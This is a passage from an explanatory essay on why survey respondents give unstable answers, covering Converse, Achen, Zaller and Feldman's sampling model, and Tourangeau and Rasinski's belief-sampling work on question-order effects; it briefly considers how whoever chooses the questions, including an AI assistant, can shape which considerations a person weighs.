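# Opinions as samples of what comes to mind, and the power of whoever asks the questions

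## Why people answer the same question differently

Response instability is the tendency of the same person to give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Survey researchers have measured it for decades and still disagree about its cause. According to one influential family of theories, it occurs because people hold many reasons on most issues, some of which conflict, and answer from the few that happen to come to mind. Researchers developed the idea to interpret polls, but it applies to anyone who forms a view while someone else asks the questions.

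*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a schoolteacher who was interviewed twice for an American telephone survey in 1987. In May, when asked about the proper level of government services, the teacher emphatically wanted more of them. The teacher said that the country faced an educational crisis, that schools badly needed money, and that any cut in federal spending would shrink funds that were already too small. In June, when asked the same question, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the crisis in education. The paper paraphrases these answers because a university ethics committee would not allow the teacher's own words to be printed.

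The case is awkward because the teacher had a definite answer and a sensible reason both times. The teacher may really have changed sides in those few weeks, and one person proves little, but the pattern is too common for sudden changes of mind to be a good explanation.

### How often answers change

The US National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, interviewed the same people in January and June 1980. One question asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a big mistake. Another asked whether the government should cut services to reduce spending or keep them as they were. People placed themselves on a seven-point scale, and Zaller and Feldman grouped the answers into two sides, a middle, and a category for people who were unsure. Between 45 and 55 percent of people fell in the same category both times, compared with about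 30 percent expected by chance.

About half the public gave different answers in January and June, but most of those people did not switch sides. The cells of the two tables add up to about 13 percent of people switching sides on Russia and about 10 percent on services. Everyone else who changed moved into or out of the middle or "unsure".

How often people change their answers also depends on the format of the question and how carefully they answer it. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) use 59 surveys to estimate that typically about 25 percent of respondents give a different answer when asked the same question again, even when nothing relevant has changed and they don't remember being asked before. PPC Land, a trade news site that covered their work, reports an experiment in which instability was near 50 percent when people had two seconds to answer and 26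 percent when they had six.

People also change their answers to questions outside politics. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of the financial advice that AI language models give, draws on an American survey of household finances that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. Among 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41 percent chose a different answer, although only 7.5 percent moved by two levels or more.

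The financial crisis of 2008 fell between those two interviews, so some of these people had good reason to answer differently. Researchers who ask only twice cannot tell a change of mind from random fluctuation. Zaller and Feldman concede this about the 1980 figures too, but point to surveys with three and five rounds of interviews, in which nearly all the instability looks random. Shorter gaps between interviews also help. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), people answered the same questions on race and immigration twice, two weeks apart, and their answers correlated at an average of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's analysis suggests that there was little true change in those two weeks. Some people may also have remembered their first answers, which would make the answers look steadier than they were.

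### No attitude, or a vague question

Before the theories about memory there were two main explanations, and they put the fault in opposite places.

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that people answer the same question differently because many of them have no real attitude on many of the issues that politicians fight over. They answer anyway, to oblige the interviewer, and choose almost at random. Political scientists came to call such answers non-attitudes. Converse had data from the same voters at intervals of about two years. On a typical policy question, only thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. He had no repeated interviews with politicians, but he estimated from roll-call votes that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have kept to the same side. Stronger evidence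 came from the third round of interviews. People's first-round answers predicted their third-round answers just as well as their second-round answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse found only one plausible simple model that would produce this pattern, in which some people never change their opinions and the rest give statistically random answers.

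That model almost perfectly fitted answers on whether government or private business should provide services such as housing and electrical power. It fitted other issues less well, and Converse supposed that a small extra group had genuinely changed their minds on those. He had tested the housing and power question first because it seemed the most likely to fit. It was abstract, and he thought most people had never considered it before the interview and never would again. His evidence is therefore strongest on the issue where his thesis is easiest to believe, and it supports the thesis less strongly on issues such as schools or jobs.

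Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that most people have stable attitudes but answer inconsistently because survey questions and their answer options are vague. A person has to work out which option fits a settled view, and may choose differently each time. Achen estimated the size of this "measurement error" and, after allowing for it, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in the earlier data to the questions. The result mattered to him because citizens with no real views on policy can hardly hold politicians to account for it, and in that case, he wrote, "democratic theory loses its starting point".

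Converse had anticipated the objection that his questions were at fault. He said they were the questions citizens face in politics, so their trouble in answering was itself informative. He also found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, nearly as stable as party loyalty. It is hard to call a question simply bad when it works well for those who care about the subject. Achen, however, noticed that Converse had reworded his questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple versions were so difficult to answer.

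The argument is still not fully settled. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) estimated that only 20 to 40 percent of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues. They concluded that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, which is closer to Converse's position. Jenke and King ask in their title whether respondents or researchers are to blame, and begin their answer with "Neither".

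Neither account fits the teacher well. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an earlier paper on the same survey, Zaller and Feldman (1987) described the dispute as "vague minds" versus "vague questions". The teacher's thinking was clear in both May and June. Achen's explanation fits better, because "government services" is a vague phrase that covers both classrooms and bloated offices. But that vagueness alone doesn't explain why the teacher thought of classrooms one month and offices the next, or show which answer was closer to a true underlying attitude.

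Zaller and Feldman found a better guide in a 1981 book by Jennifer Hochschild, who had interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who lived on welfare and refused to work. Sartori had at least two opinions rather than none, and his answer depended on which one he was thinking about.

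### Considerations, the store and the sample

The theories that grew out of cases like these use a few terms that an everyday decision can introduce. Suppose Nadia is offered a job abroad. The salary is higher, her present work bores her, and she has always wanted to learn the language. But her parents are getting old, and her partner would have to give up a job he likes.

Each of these is a **consideration**, meaning any reason that might lead a person to decide an issue one way rather than another. The definition follows Zaller's in *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, though he had only political issues in mind. A consideration need not be a good or carefully worked out reason. If the words "Pentagon waste" cross someone's mind during a question about defence spending, they count as a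 consideration.

The **store** is all the considerations on an issue that a person holds in memory. No interviewer can see it, and Nadia cannot recall all of hers at once. The **sample** is the set of considerations that come to mind on one occasion and enter the answer. On Monday, after a tedious meeting, a colleague asks Nadia whether she will go. She thinks of the boredom and the salary, and says that she probably will. On Sunday evening, a friend asks the same question just after Nadia has spoken to her mother on the phone. She thinks of her parents, and says that she probably won't. She has learned nothing new since Monday, and her store has not changed.

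**Accessibility** is how easily a person can retrieve a consideration from memory, and it rises when the person has recently thought about it. **Salience** is whether the person has the consideration in mind when answering. A consideration can be accessible without being salient. For the rest of Sunday evening, her parents' age is highly accessible to Nadia, since the slightest cue would bring it back to mind, but it is salient only if she is thinking of it when she answers. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, chance plays a large part in what comes to mind, and recent thought about a consideration only makes it more likely to do so.

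**Ambivalence** means holding considerations on both sides of an issue, whether or not one notices the conflict. A person can be ambivalent without feeling torn, as Nadia was on both Monday and Sunday. In the 1987 survey, interviewers asked half of the respondents to say what came to mind about each side of an issue before they answered. Somewhat over 40 percent of them gave reasons that pointed in opposite directions within a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over the two interviews together. Zaller and Feldman also found that conflict within one interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would later change, whereas conflict across the two interviews did help to predict it. They concluded that people are often unaware of their own conflict as they answer. The finding is only suggestive, because the coders sorting the remarks disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases, but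 it is what one would expect if Nadia was fairly typical.

*How We Do Things with Surveys (2025)* compares asking a survey question to playing an arcade claw machine. A glass box holds a mix of prizes. Each type of prize stands for one of the available answers, and the person's considerations determine each type's share of the mix. The researcher lowers a claw and tries to pull out a prize. Even a skilled player can't be sure what will come up, and the more mixed the prizes are, the less predictable the result. The paper stresses that the comparison is limited because people, unlike arcade machines, aren't passive. Some respondents answer to show loyalty to a party or to annoy a pollster they distrust, and a change in such an answer doesn't necessarily mean that different considerations came to mind.

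But it does matter who asks the questions. In most conversations one side has more say over what gets discussed, and in a survey the imbalance is extreme because the researcher writes both the questions and the permitted answers. This may disadvantage uncertain people most. Agerberg and Christensen let respondents mark their opinions as ambiguous and found that these opinions were less stable over a year and easier to change through persuasion.

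Suppose a friend, a careers counsellor or an AI assistant designed for the purpose offers to help Nadia think the job through by asking her questions. The first six are about pay, tax and promotion. She answers them all honestly, nobody argues with her or tells her anything false, and at the end she has a view. Did whoever chose the questions also choose the considerations she based it on?

If so, the natural remedy is to ask Nadia more questions. A large random sample of voters resembles the electorate better than a small one, and a long conversation may similarly draw on more of her store of thoughts than a short one. But questions are not random draws, and a seventh question about money may only remind her of money again. We also need to find out whether asking more questions corrects the questioner's influence or adds to it.

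## Zaller's model of opinions as samples of considerations

John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the sampling idea its best-known form in 1992. His book that year covers both how people take in considerations and how they later turn some of them into an opinion. The article he published with Stanley Feldman the same year is mostly about the second process. In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, Zaller wrote that no model could describe the mind exactly and still be simple enough to test on ordinary survey data. He claimed only that his did "a plausible job of approximating what must actually occur".

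The theory was attractive because a few assumptions might explain both why people give different answers to the same question at different times and why small changes to a questionnaire push answers in a particular direction. Researchers usually handled these two problems separately.

### From a message to an answer

The book's model is known as Receive-Accept-Sample, or RAS. It has four axioms, which Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

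1. Reception: the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to come across political messages about it and understand them.
2. Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions (settled leanings such as values or party loyalty), but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
3. Accessibility: the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the less time it takes to bring that consideration, or a related one, to mind.
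4. Response: people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations that are salient or accessible to them at that moment.

Canada's 1988 election can illustrate all four. The campaign centred on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed. Suppose an opposition politician says on the evening news that the agreement would make Canada lose control of its own affairs. Many voters aren't watching or don't follow the argument, so they never receive the message. Helen, a Conservative who follows politics closely, hears and understands it. She knows who is speaking and sees that the argument conflicts with her party's position, so she rejects it. Paul usually votes Conservative too, but he pays little attention to politics and doesn't know where the parties stand on trade. The argument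 sounds reasonable to him, so he accepts it.

The argument about control gives Paul a consideration against the agreement. He already had two in favour, that foreign goods would be cheaper and that his brother works for a firm that sells to Americans. When a pollster rings the next morning, the argument about control comes to mind quickly because Paul heard it only the night before. If he thinks of nothing else, he opposes the agreement. If he also thinks of his brother and the cheaper goods, he supports it, because two of the three considerations are in favour.

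It is hard to say whether Paul has changed his attitude. In a later chapter, *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, Zaller (1992) argues that attitudes in the usual sense do not exist within the model. Instead, the balance of considerations changes, and with it the long-term probability of each answer. If Paul bases each answer on one randomly chosen consideration, his chance of opposing the agreement has risen from zero to one in three, but he could still tell several pollsters in a row that he supports it.

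### Who changes most

Zaller expressed the chance that a message changes someone's opinion as a product of two probabilities:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that people accept a message once they have received it. Political awareness, which Zaller measured with tests of factual knowledge, affects both terms. Aware people receive more messages, but they accept fewer of the ones that conflict with their predispositions because they are better at spotting the conflict.

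The table shows what happens when a message goes against people's predispositions. The reception figures for the least and most aware people come from an example of Zaller's, which Enns repeats in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (2007). The other starting figures are hypothetical.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
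| Low | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The least politically aware people rarely hear the message, though they would accept it if they did. The most aware hear it but reject it. People in the middle change their opinions most, because they hear a fair amount of political argument and often don't know why they should object to it.

This pattern depends on the message. If the message fits people's predispositions, and people at every level of awareness have a 0.9 chance of accepting it, the chances of change become 0.09, 0.45 and 0.81, and the most aware change most. If the message conflicts with their predispositions but is so prominent that everyone has a 0.9 chance of receiving it, the order reverses and the least aware change most.

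There was some evidence for the middling pattern before Zaller's book. According to Bowler and Donovan (1994), Converse found in 1962 that the most and least attentive voters kept steadier opinions during a campaign. Zaller's own best case was the Vietnam War. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the model to two opposing streams of messages, which could explain a split among American liberals between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argued that the pro-war message was much stronger at the time, and that only the best-informed liberals were picking up the new antiwar message. If liberals had simply been reasoning their way towards opposing the war, it would be odd for the moderately informed to become more supportive first. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*,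 Zaller (2012) retracts other parts of the book but still calls the core of the model sound. He adds that Vietnam was the only case in which he had made full use of the two-message version.

Other researchers have had less success with the first half of the model. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the Canadian free trade election. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65 percent knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. But aware voters who had received the messages were no better than others at matching their opinion on free trade to their predispositions. Among voters predisposed against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and 0.55 for the most aware, although Zaller's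 model implies that the most aware should have moved more.

In the theory's defence, the debate may have been so loud and familiar that even inattentive voters could make the connection. Dobrzynska and Blais accept this possibility, but they point out that the theory doesn't define "intense" or "familiar" precisely. Anyone who gets a result that doesn't fit the theory can decide afterwards that the messages must have been of a different kind.

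Enns's more basic objection is that people who follow politics hear more from both sides. Suppose the news carries 20 liberal messages on an issue and 10 conservative ones. Someone who receives nine in ten of them hears 18 liberal and 9 conservative messages, and someone who receives one in ten hears 2 and 1. Two-thirds of what each person hears is liberal, and Enns argues that this proportion is what changes opinions. In his data on Vietnam and defence spending, the most and least informed Americans changed their opinions at the same time and in the same direction. On Vietnam, Enns compared people by education, whereas Zaller found his split among liberals in particular, so they may both be right about the war.

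The first half of the model covers how considerations enter the store. The second half matters more for someone like Nadia, whose considerations are already there when the questions begin.

### Three axioms and some arithmetic

Zaller and Feldman leave out reception and resistance and begin with whatever a person already has in mind. They add an ambivalence axiom, under which most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. They keep the response axiom, by which people average across the considerations that are salient when they answer. Their accessibility axiom differs slightly from the one in the book, in that recent thought makes a consideration only "somewhat more likely to be sampled" rather than quicker to recall.

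The number of considerations can vary. Someone who has thought hard about an issue may have several in mind and average them, while someone who rarely thinks about it and is hurrying through a long questionnaire may answer from only the first one that comes to mind.

Zaller and Feldman illustrate the idea with a person whose considerations on some issue are 80 percent liberal and 20 percent conservative. If she answers each time from a single consideration drawn at random, she will give the liberal answer 80 percent of the time over the long run. They don't work out how often two of her answers would agree, but it follows directly. She agrees with herself if both answers are liberal or both are conservative:

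(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

So she gives the same answer twice 68 percent of the time and contradicts herself the other 32 percent, even though her considerations have not changed and lean heavily to one side.

Now suppose she draws three considerations each time, independently, and goes with the majority. She gives a liberal answer if all three are liberal, or if two are liberal and one is conservative. The conservative one can come first, second or third, so there are three ways for the second case to happen:

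(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) + 3 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The chance of a conservative answer is the remaining 0.104. Two answers therefore agree with this probability:

(0.896 × 0.896) + (0.104 × 0.104) ≈ 0.803 + 0.011 ≈ 0.81

If she draws three considerations instead of one, the agreement between her answers rises from 68 to 81 percent, and her answers match the leaning of her store about 90 percent of the time instead of 80. Extra draws don't make someone with an evenly split store more consistent, and she still agrees with herself half the time.

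Zaller's model fits the finding, repeatedly made by researchers who believed in stable attitudes, that people's answers fluctuate around a fairly stable average. It also fits Converse's observation that first-round answers predicted third-round answers as well as they predicted second-round ones. If people draw a new sample from an unchanged store of considerations at each interview, the time between interviews makes no difference. But Achen's theory of stable attitudes and vague questions can explain the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which theory is right.

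A better test is whether people with more considerations in mind give steadier answers. Early studies didn't find that politically aware people gave steadier answers, but Zaller and Feldman cite later studies by each of them that did. Those studies measured awareness by testing political knowledge. People also tend to answer more steadily about matters close to everyday life, which most of them have thought about.

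The arithmetic assumes that each draw is independent and that every consideration in the store is equally likely to be drawn. The accessibility axiom contradicts the second assumption, since recent thoughts are more likely to be drawn. Taking more draws reduces the effect of luck, but it does not correct for a tendency to draw the same kind of consideration each time.

### What people said in 1987

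To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman tried to get people to describe the considerations that came to mind as they answered questions. They did this in a pilot study for the National Election Studies, which included the interviews with the schoolteacher. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, provide more or fewer services, and make special efforts to help Black Americans.

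The researchers randomly divided people into two groups. In one, people answered each question in the normal way, and the interviewer then asked what exactly had gone through their minds. Zaller and Feldman call these follow-up questions retrospective probes. In the other group, the interviewer read each question but asked people to discuss its main ideas before they answered. These requests are called stop-and-think probes. On jobs, for example, people said what came to mind about the government making sure that everyone had a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. The interviewer then read the question again and took their answer.

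Experienced coders classified each remark by the side it favoured and by its subject, using more than 140 categories. People averaged 2.9 usable remarks per issue when they commented after answering and 3.7 when they had to stop and think first.

#### Signs of ambivalence

The researchers counted three signs of ambivalence. Some people made remarks on opposite sides. Others said they were torn, with comments such as "That's a tough question". Some made a single remark that acknowledged both sides, for instance that people should get ahead on their own but the government should help when necessary. Over the two interviews, between 36 and 48 percent of people in the retrospective group showed at least one of these signs, depending on the issue. In the stop-and-think group, about 75 percent did.

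Zaller and Feldman think the lower figures understate ambivalence, because people explaining an answer they have just given will mention their reasons for it and leave out much else. That is plausible, but the interviewers' stop-and-think probes covered both sides of the issue, which invites people to say something about each. Zaller and Feldman reply that the probes introduced no new ideas and didn't push anyone in a particular direction. Even so, how many people looked ambivalent depended heavily on how the interviewers asked.

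Two of the people interviewed show how loosely an answer can be connected to the considerations a person mentions. One man opposed job guarantees both times, so a pollster would have called him stable. In May he thought that guarantees were un-American and unfair if some people refused to work, but he also said that society had a duty to help the needy. In June he gave only reasons against guarantees. A woman mentioned both the work ethic and the government's duties to people in each interview, but changed from a conservative answer to a liberal one. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she may have "tossed a mental coin". Her case doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which answers change because different considerations come to mind, since hers were roughly the same both times.

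#### Remarks and answers

If people answer from what is on their minds, their remarks should match their answers. The average correlation with their answers was about 0.70 for remarks made after answering and about 0.40 for remarks made beforehand, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By contrast, some psychological experiments found no relationship between the thoughts people reported and their judgements, apparently because people had recalled an earlier judgement instead of working out a new one.

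Zaller and Feldman say the correlations are not "clinching evidence" that the thoughts caused the answers. The higher figure is especially doubtful evidence, because people who have just given an answer may look for reasons to defend it. People who make their remarks before answering can't be defending an answer they have already given, although they may have had a view in mind all along. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.40 to coding errors, because it is easier to tell which side a remark supports when someone is defending an answer than when they are discussing what a phrase means to them.

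#### Consistency and stability

The theory also implies that people whose considerations all point the same way should give the most stable answers. Zaller and Feldman scored each person's consistency as the difference between the number of liberal and conservative remarks, divided by the total number of liberal, conservative and ambivalent remarks. Someone who made four liberal remarks and one conservative one would score 3/5, or 0.6. Scores range from 0, for an even split, to 1, when every remark favoured the same side.

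The table gives the percentage of people who answered the same way in May and June. Each range covers the three issues.

| Consistency of remarks | Explained after answering | Discussed before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–59% | 54–63% |
| 0.01–0.50 | 70–80% | 68–83% |
| 0.51–0.99 | 77–80% | 73–84% |
| 1 | 87–96% | 73–88% |

People whose remarks were evenly split were about as likely to change their answer as to repeat it, as the theory implies, although there were only 7 to 16 of them on each issue in each group. Stability generally rose with consistency. This relationship was statistically significant in five of the six tests and narrowly missed significance in the sixth. The theory also implies that people whose remarks were perfectly consistent would give perfectly stable answers, but they didn't, particularly in the stop-and-think group.

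Zaller and Feldman again blame coding. Coders disagreed about a substantial minority of cases, and for about a tenth of remarks they could not tell which side the remark supported. The relationship was weakest on the questions with the most unclassifiable remarks, which supports this explanation, though the comparison uses only a handful of data points.

Another reason to be careful with the strong result in the middle column is that the consistency score combines remarks from both interviews. If someone changes sides for any reason and then defends each answer, the remarks will point in opposite directions and the score will fall. The inconsistent remarks would then be a result of the changed answer, not its cause. The right-hand column is less open to this objection because people made those remarks first, and it shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

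The pilot study therefore supports the sampling theory without proving it. Zaller and Feldman's main argument for the theory is that it explains so many findings. They list seventeen that they would expect from their three axioms, from unstable answers to the effects of question order, and they doubt that anyone could easily find an equally simple theory that explains as much. They mark one of the seventeen as unconfirmed, namely that people give more reliable answers when they are prompted to think more carefully first.

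### Persuasion by framing

People usually think of persuasion as giving someone a new reason or convincing them that one of their reasons is wrong. The politician on television persuaded Paul this way, by giving him a new consideration. Zaller and Feldman also describe **persuasion by framing**, in which a speaker discusses an issue in a way that highlights some considerations rather than others, and people then base their opinions on the highlighted ones. This can change their opinions without giving them any new beliefs.

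They cite the political scientist John Mueller, who found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam rose when a survey question mentioned communism. Most Americans already opposed communism, and everyone could have known that it had something to do with the wars. But Mueller observed that people had to be reminded of it before their anti-communism fully affected their answers.

The person asking can have a similar effect. In 1986, a *New York Times* poll found that 37 percent of Black Americans approved of President Reagan, while a *Washington Post* poll shortly afterwards found only 23 percent. The *Post* used Black interviewers, who told people that the survey was about the attitudes of Black Americans. This may have made race more salient when respondents judged Reagan, or some respondents may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Zaller and Feldman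 acknowledge that deliberate misreporting would not support their theory, and the two polls can't show which explanation is right.

According to the theory, framing should have little effect on people whose considerations all favour the same side, since any reminder leads them to the same answer. It should have the most effect on people with a fairly even mix. Nadia has such a mix, so six questions about money could lead her to favour the job abroad, and six about her parents could lead her to oppose it.

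Framing also avoids the resistance that other persuasion meets. Helen could reject the politician's argument because she recognised that it came from the other side. A person has much less to object to in a reminder of something she already believes. But the effect may not last, because a reminder changes only what is easy to recall, and something else may be easier to recall next week. A new consideration, by contrast, permanently changes the balance of the store. Even a temporary effect can matter, though, if she signs the contract before it fades.

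### Unstable but authentic

Zaller and Feldman place themselves between Converse and Achen. They agree with Converse that many people are uncertain about political issues, and that vague survey questions are only part of the problem. But they reject his view that people who keep changing their answers are mostly guessing. The schoolteacher, for example, had a real reason for each answer. They write that an opinion is not "necessarily lacking in authenticity" even if the reason for it is only briefly on someone's mind.

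They apply the same reasoning to polls. If half the people in a country have stores of considerations that are 80 percent liberal, the other half have stores that are 80 percent conservative, and everyone answers from a single random draw, every large poll will show the country split about evenly. That accurately reflects the country's considerations, yet about 32 percent of people will change their answers from one poll to the next. If a poll finds that 55 percent of Americans approve of the president, Zaller and Feldman would conclude that the public's considerations are favourable on balance, rather than that a fixed 55 percent firmly support him. They would expect a somewhat different 55 percent to approve in the next poll.

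This is a reasonable defence of people who change their minds from one interview to the next, but its standard is low. An opinion meets it if the considerations behind it are really the person's own, however they came to mind. Nadia's answer after six questions about money would meet it, and so would the opposite answer after six questions about her parents.

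## How earlier questions change which beliefs are recalled

Zaller and Feldman's three axioms imply that a recent thought is more likely to enter an answer, but they don't explain how a question about one subject changes the answer to a question about another. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, addressed that problem using psychological research on memory. An earlier question can affect any of the four steps into which they divided answering: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, combining these into a judgement, and choosing a response.

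Tourangeau and Rasinski use "belief" loosely, for memories, images and feelings as well as general statements, so it means much the same as Zaller's "consideration". Zaller and Feldman argue that most citizens have no ready-made attitude as specific as survey questions require, whereas Tourangeau and Rasinski think of an attitude as a lasting network of linked beliefs in memory. But they too expect unstable answers, because people in a hurried interview retrieve only part of the network, and the part that is easiest to retrieve may not be the most important.

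### Four steps and one question

Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth whether a married woman who doesn't want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Ruth has mixed feelings about abortion and no answer ready.

She first has to interpret the question. People have many reasons for not wanting another child, some of them medical, and if Ruth thinks of those she may say yes. But suppose the interviewer has just asked about abortion in cases where there is a strong chance that the baby has a serious defect. Smith suggests in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* that the later question then looks narrower. Since it doesn't mention birth defects, people may infer that it excludes every other special circumstance too.

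Ruth then retrieves some of her beliefs. In a network, recalling one belief makes the beliefs linked to it easier to recall. Similarly, in memory experiments, people decide more quickly whether "apple" was on a list after being asked whether "fruit" was. If the interviewer has asked Ruth about women's rights, the thought that a woman should decide for herself may come to mind sooner when the subject turns to abortion, even if Ruth doesn't notice the connection. If her answer shifts towards the beliefs that an earlier question brought to mind, psychologists call this a **carryover effect**.

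Next the respondent combines the beliefs she has recalled, deciding how far each favours one side and how much it counts. She may also compare the case she is asked about with another. Most people consider a serious birth defect a strong reason for an abortion, so not wanting more children may seem a weaker reason beside it than it would alone.

Finally, Ruth has to choose one of the permitted responses. If she has already said yes to several questions about abortion, she may say no to this one so that the interviewer doesn't take her for an extremist, or she may say yes again to seem consistent. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect people to aim for consistency if they care about the issue and for moderation if they don't.

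The earlier question changes which beliefs Ruth recalls only at the retrieval step, and a shift in the poll figures doesn't show which step produced it. For example, Smith reports an experiment in which asking the birth-defect question first lowered support for abortion in the married woman's case from 69 to 56 percent among people who accepted abortion for birth defects. Among those who rejected it, support fell by almost exactly as much, from 19 to 6 percent. That looks more like a change in how everyone read the question, or in what they compared it with, than a reminder that worked on some people and not others. However, the second group had only about 50 people in each half of the experiment.

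### Telling recall from interpretation

Tourangeau and Rasinski tried to separate the steps in experiments first reported in 1986. One concerned the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Most people had no beliefs about it to retrieve, so they had to guess what it was for. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before the question about the bill, 27.5 percent of people favoured it and 55 percent said they didn't know. When the same inflation questions were further apart, only 8.8 percent favoured it and 71.2 percent didn't know. After neutral questions, the figures were 12.5 and 62.5 percent. People apparently took the block as a hint that the bill was meant to control inflation. In a similar experiment on another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the researchers made the wording clearer.

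Abortion is a better subject for studying recall because people don't need clues from earlier questions to know what it is. In another experiment, people answered four questions about women's rights, four about traditional values, or some neutral ones, all scattered among unrelated items. Support for legal abortion was highest after the questions on women's rights, lowest after those on traditional values, and in between after the neutral ones. An experiment on welfare spending gave similar results.

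If earlier questions work by changing what people recall, they should also change only some people's answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski's earlier interviews suggested that people who support legal abortion connect it with women's rights, while opponents don't, or do so less directly. A committed supporter would think of a woman's right to choose without a reminder, and a committed opponent has no such belief to be reminded of. The questions should therefore most affect people like Ruth, who can see abortion as a matter of women's rights but wouldn't always do so unprompted. They should have less effect on anyone who recalls an overall verdict, such as "I'm against abortion", without going back over the reasons.

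### An answer as an average

In 2000, Tourangeau and Rasinski, now with the psychologist Lance Rips, set out the **belief-sampling model**, which expresses the retrieving and combining steps as a formula. Each belief has a value that shows which side it favours and how strongly, and the answer is the average of the values of the beliefs retrieved:

Answer = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of beliefs that come to mind, and s₁ to sₙ are their values.

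Suppose Nadia's opinion about her job offer is scored from −3 (definitely stay) to +3 (definitely go). The salary is worth +3, her boredom +2 and the new language +1, while her parents' age and her partner's job are worth −3 each. On Monday she thinks of the salary and the boredom, so her answer is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. On Sunday she thinks only of her parents, and her answer is −3. If all five reasons came to mind, the average would be 0. The strength of each reason matters, because a simple count would favour going by three to two.

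The model predicts that answers on two occasions will agree more closely if people retrieve more beliefs each time, and if more of the same beliefs come to mind both times. Some algebra shows how these combine. Suppose each person retrieves n beliefs on each occasion, and a proportion q of them are the same both times. Let B be the variance (a measure of spread) between the average values of different people's stores, and W the variance among the beliefs within one person's store. If the beliefs that come to mind are otherwise a random selection from a large store, the correlation between the two sets of answers is:

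r = (B + qW/n) / (B + W/n)

The table gives the result when B and W are equal, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Beliefs retrieved each time | No overlap | Half the same | All the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Answers become steadier down the "no overlap" column because larger samples are less subject to luck, and across the rows because people are repeating themselves. If the same beliefs come to mind on both occasions, the answers agree perfectly, even if only two beliefs are recalled and they are untypical of the store. A friend who always started by asking about the salary might hear the same enthusiastic answer from Nadia every week, but we would learn nothing about her parents or her partner from how steady it was.

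If a person's beliefs all have similar values, W is close to zero and it hardly matters which of them come to mind. This fits Zaller and Feldman's finding that people whose remarks were consistent gave steadier answers. Koriat and Adiv (2012) used the sampling idea to study confidence. They had people accept or reject the same statements about social beliefs six times and say how confident they were, then analysed the results with a model in which people decide by sampling from a pool of associated ideas.

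### Who moved in the 1989 experiments

Tourangeau and Rasinski published two further studies with Norman Bradburn and Roy D'Andrade in 1989. For one of them, *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, interviewers telephoned people twice to ask about legal abortion, welfare spending, the proposed "Star Wars" missile defence system, and American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In the second interview, the researchers varied the questions asked immediately or shortly before the one on each issue. Some people answered several questions about America's part in the Vietnam War before the one about aid to the Contras, while others answered questions about Cuba. The earlier questions changed the answers on three of the four issues.

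Smith gives figures for two of them, from surveys in Chicago. One set of questions was about the government's responsibility to help, and the other was about economic individualism, the idea that people should get ahead by their own efforts. People answered one set before the question on welfare spending and the other set after it, so Smith could sort them by how far they agreed with each. Among people who agreed strongly with the statements on government responsibility, 52.5 percent wanted more welfare spending when the questions on individualism came first, compared with 78.1 percent when the questions on responsibility came first. The table shows this shift and the others, in percentage points. Support on the Contras question was always lower after questions about Vietnam than after questions about Cuba.

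| Target question | Earlier questions used to sort people | Shift with low agreement | Shift with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More welfare spending | Government responsibility | 9.9 | 25.6 |
| More welfare spending | Economic individualism | 10.3 | 18.1 |
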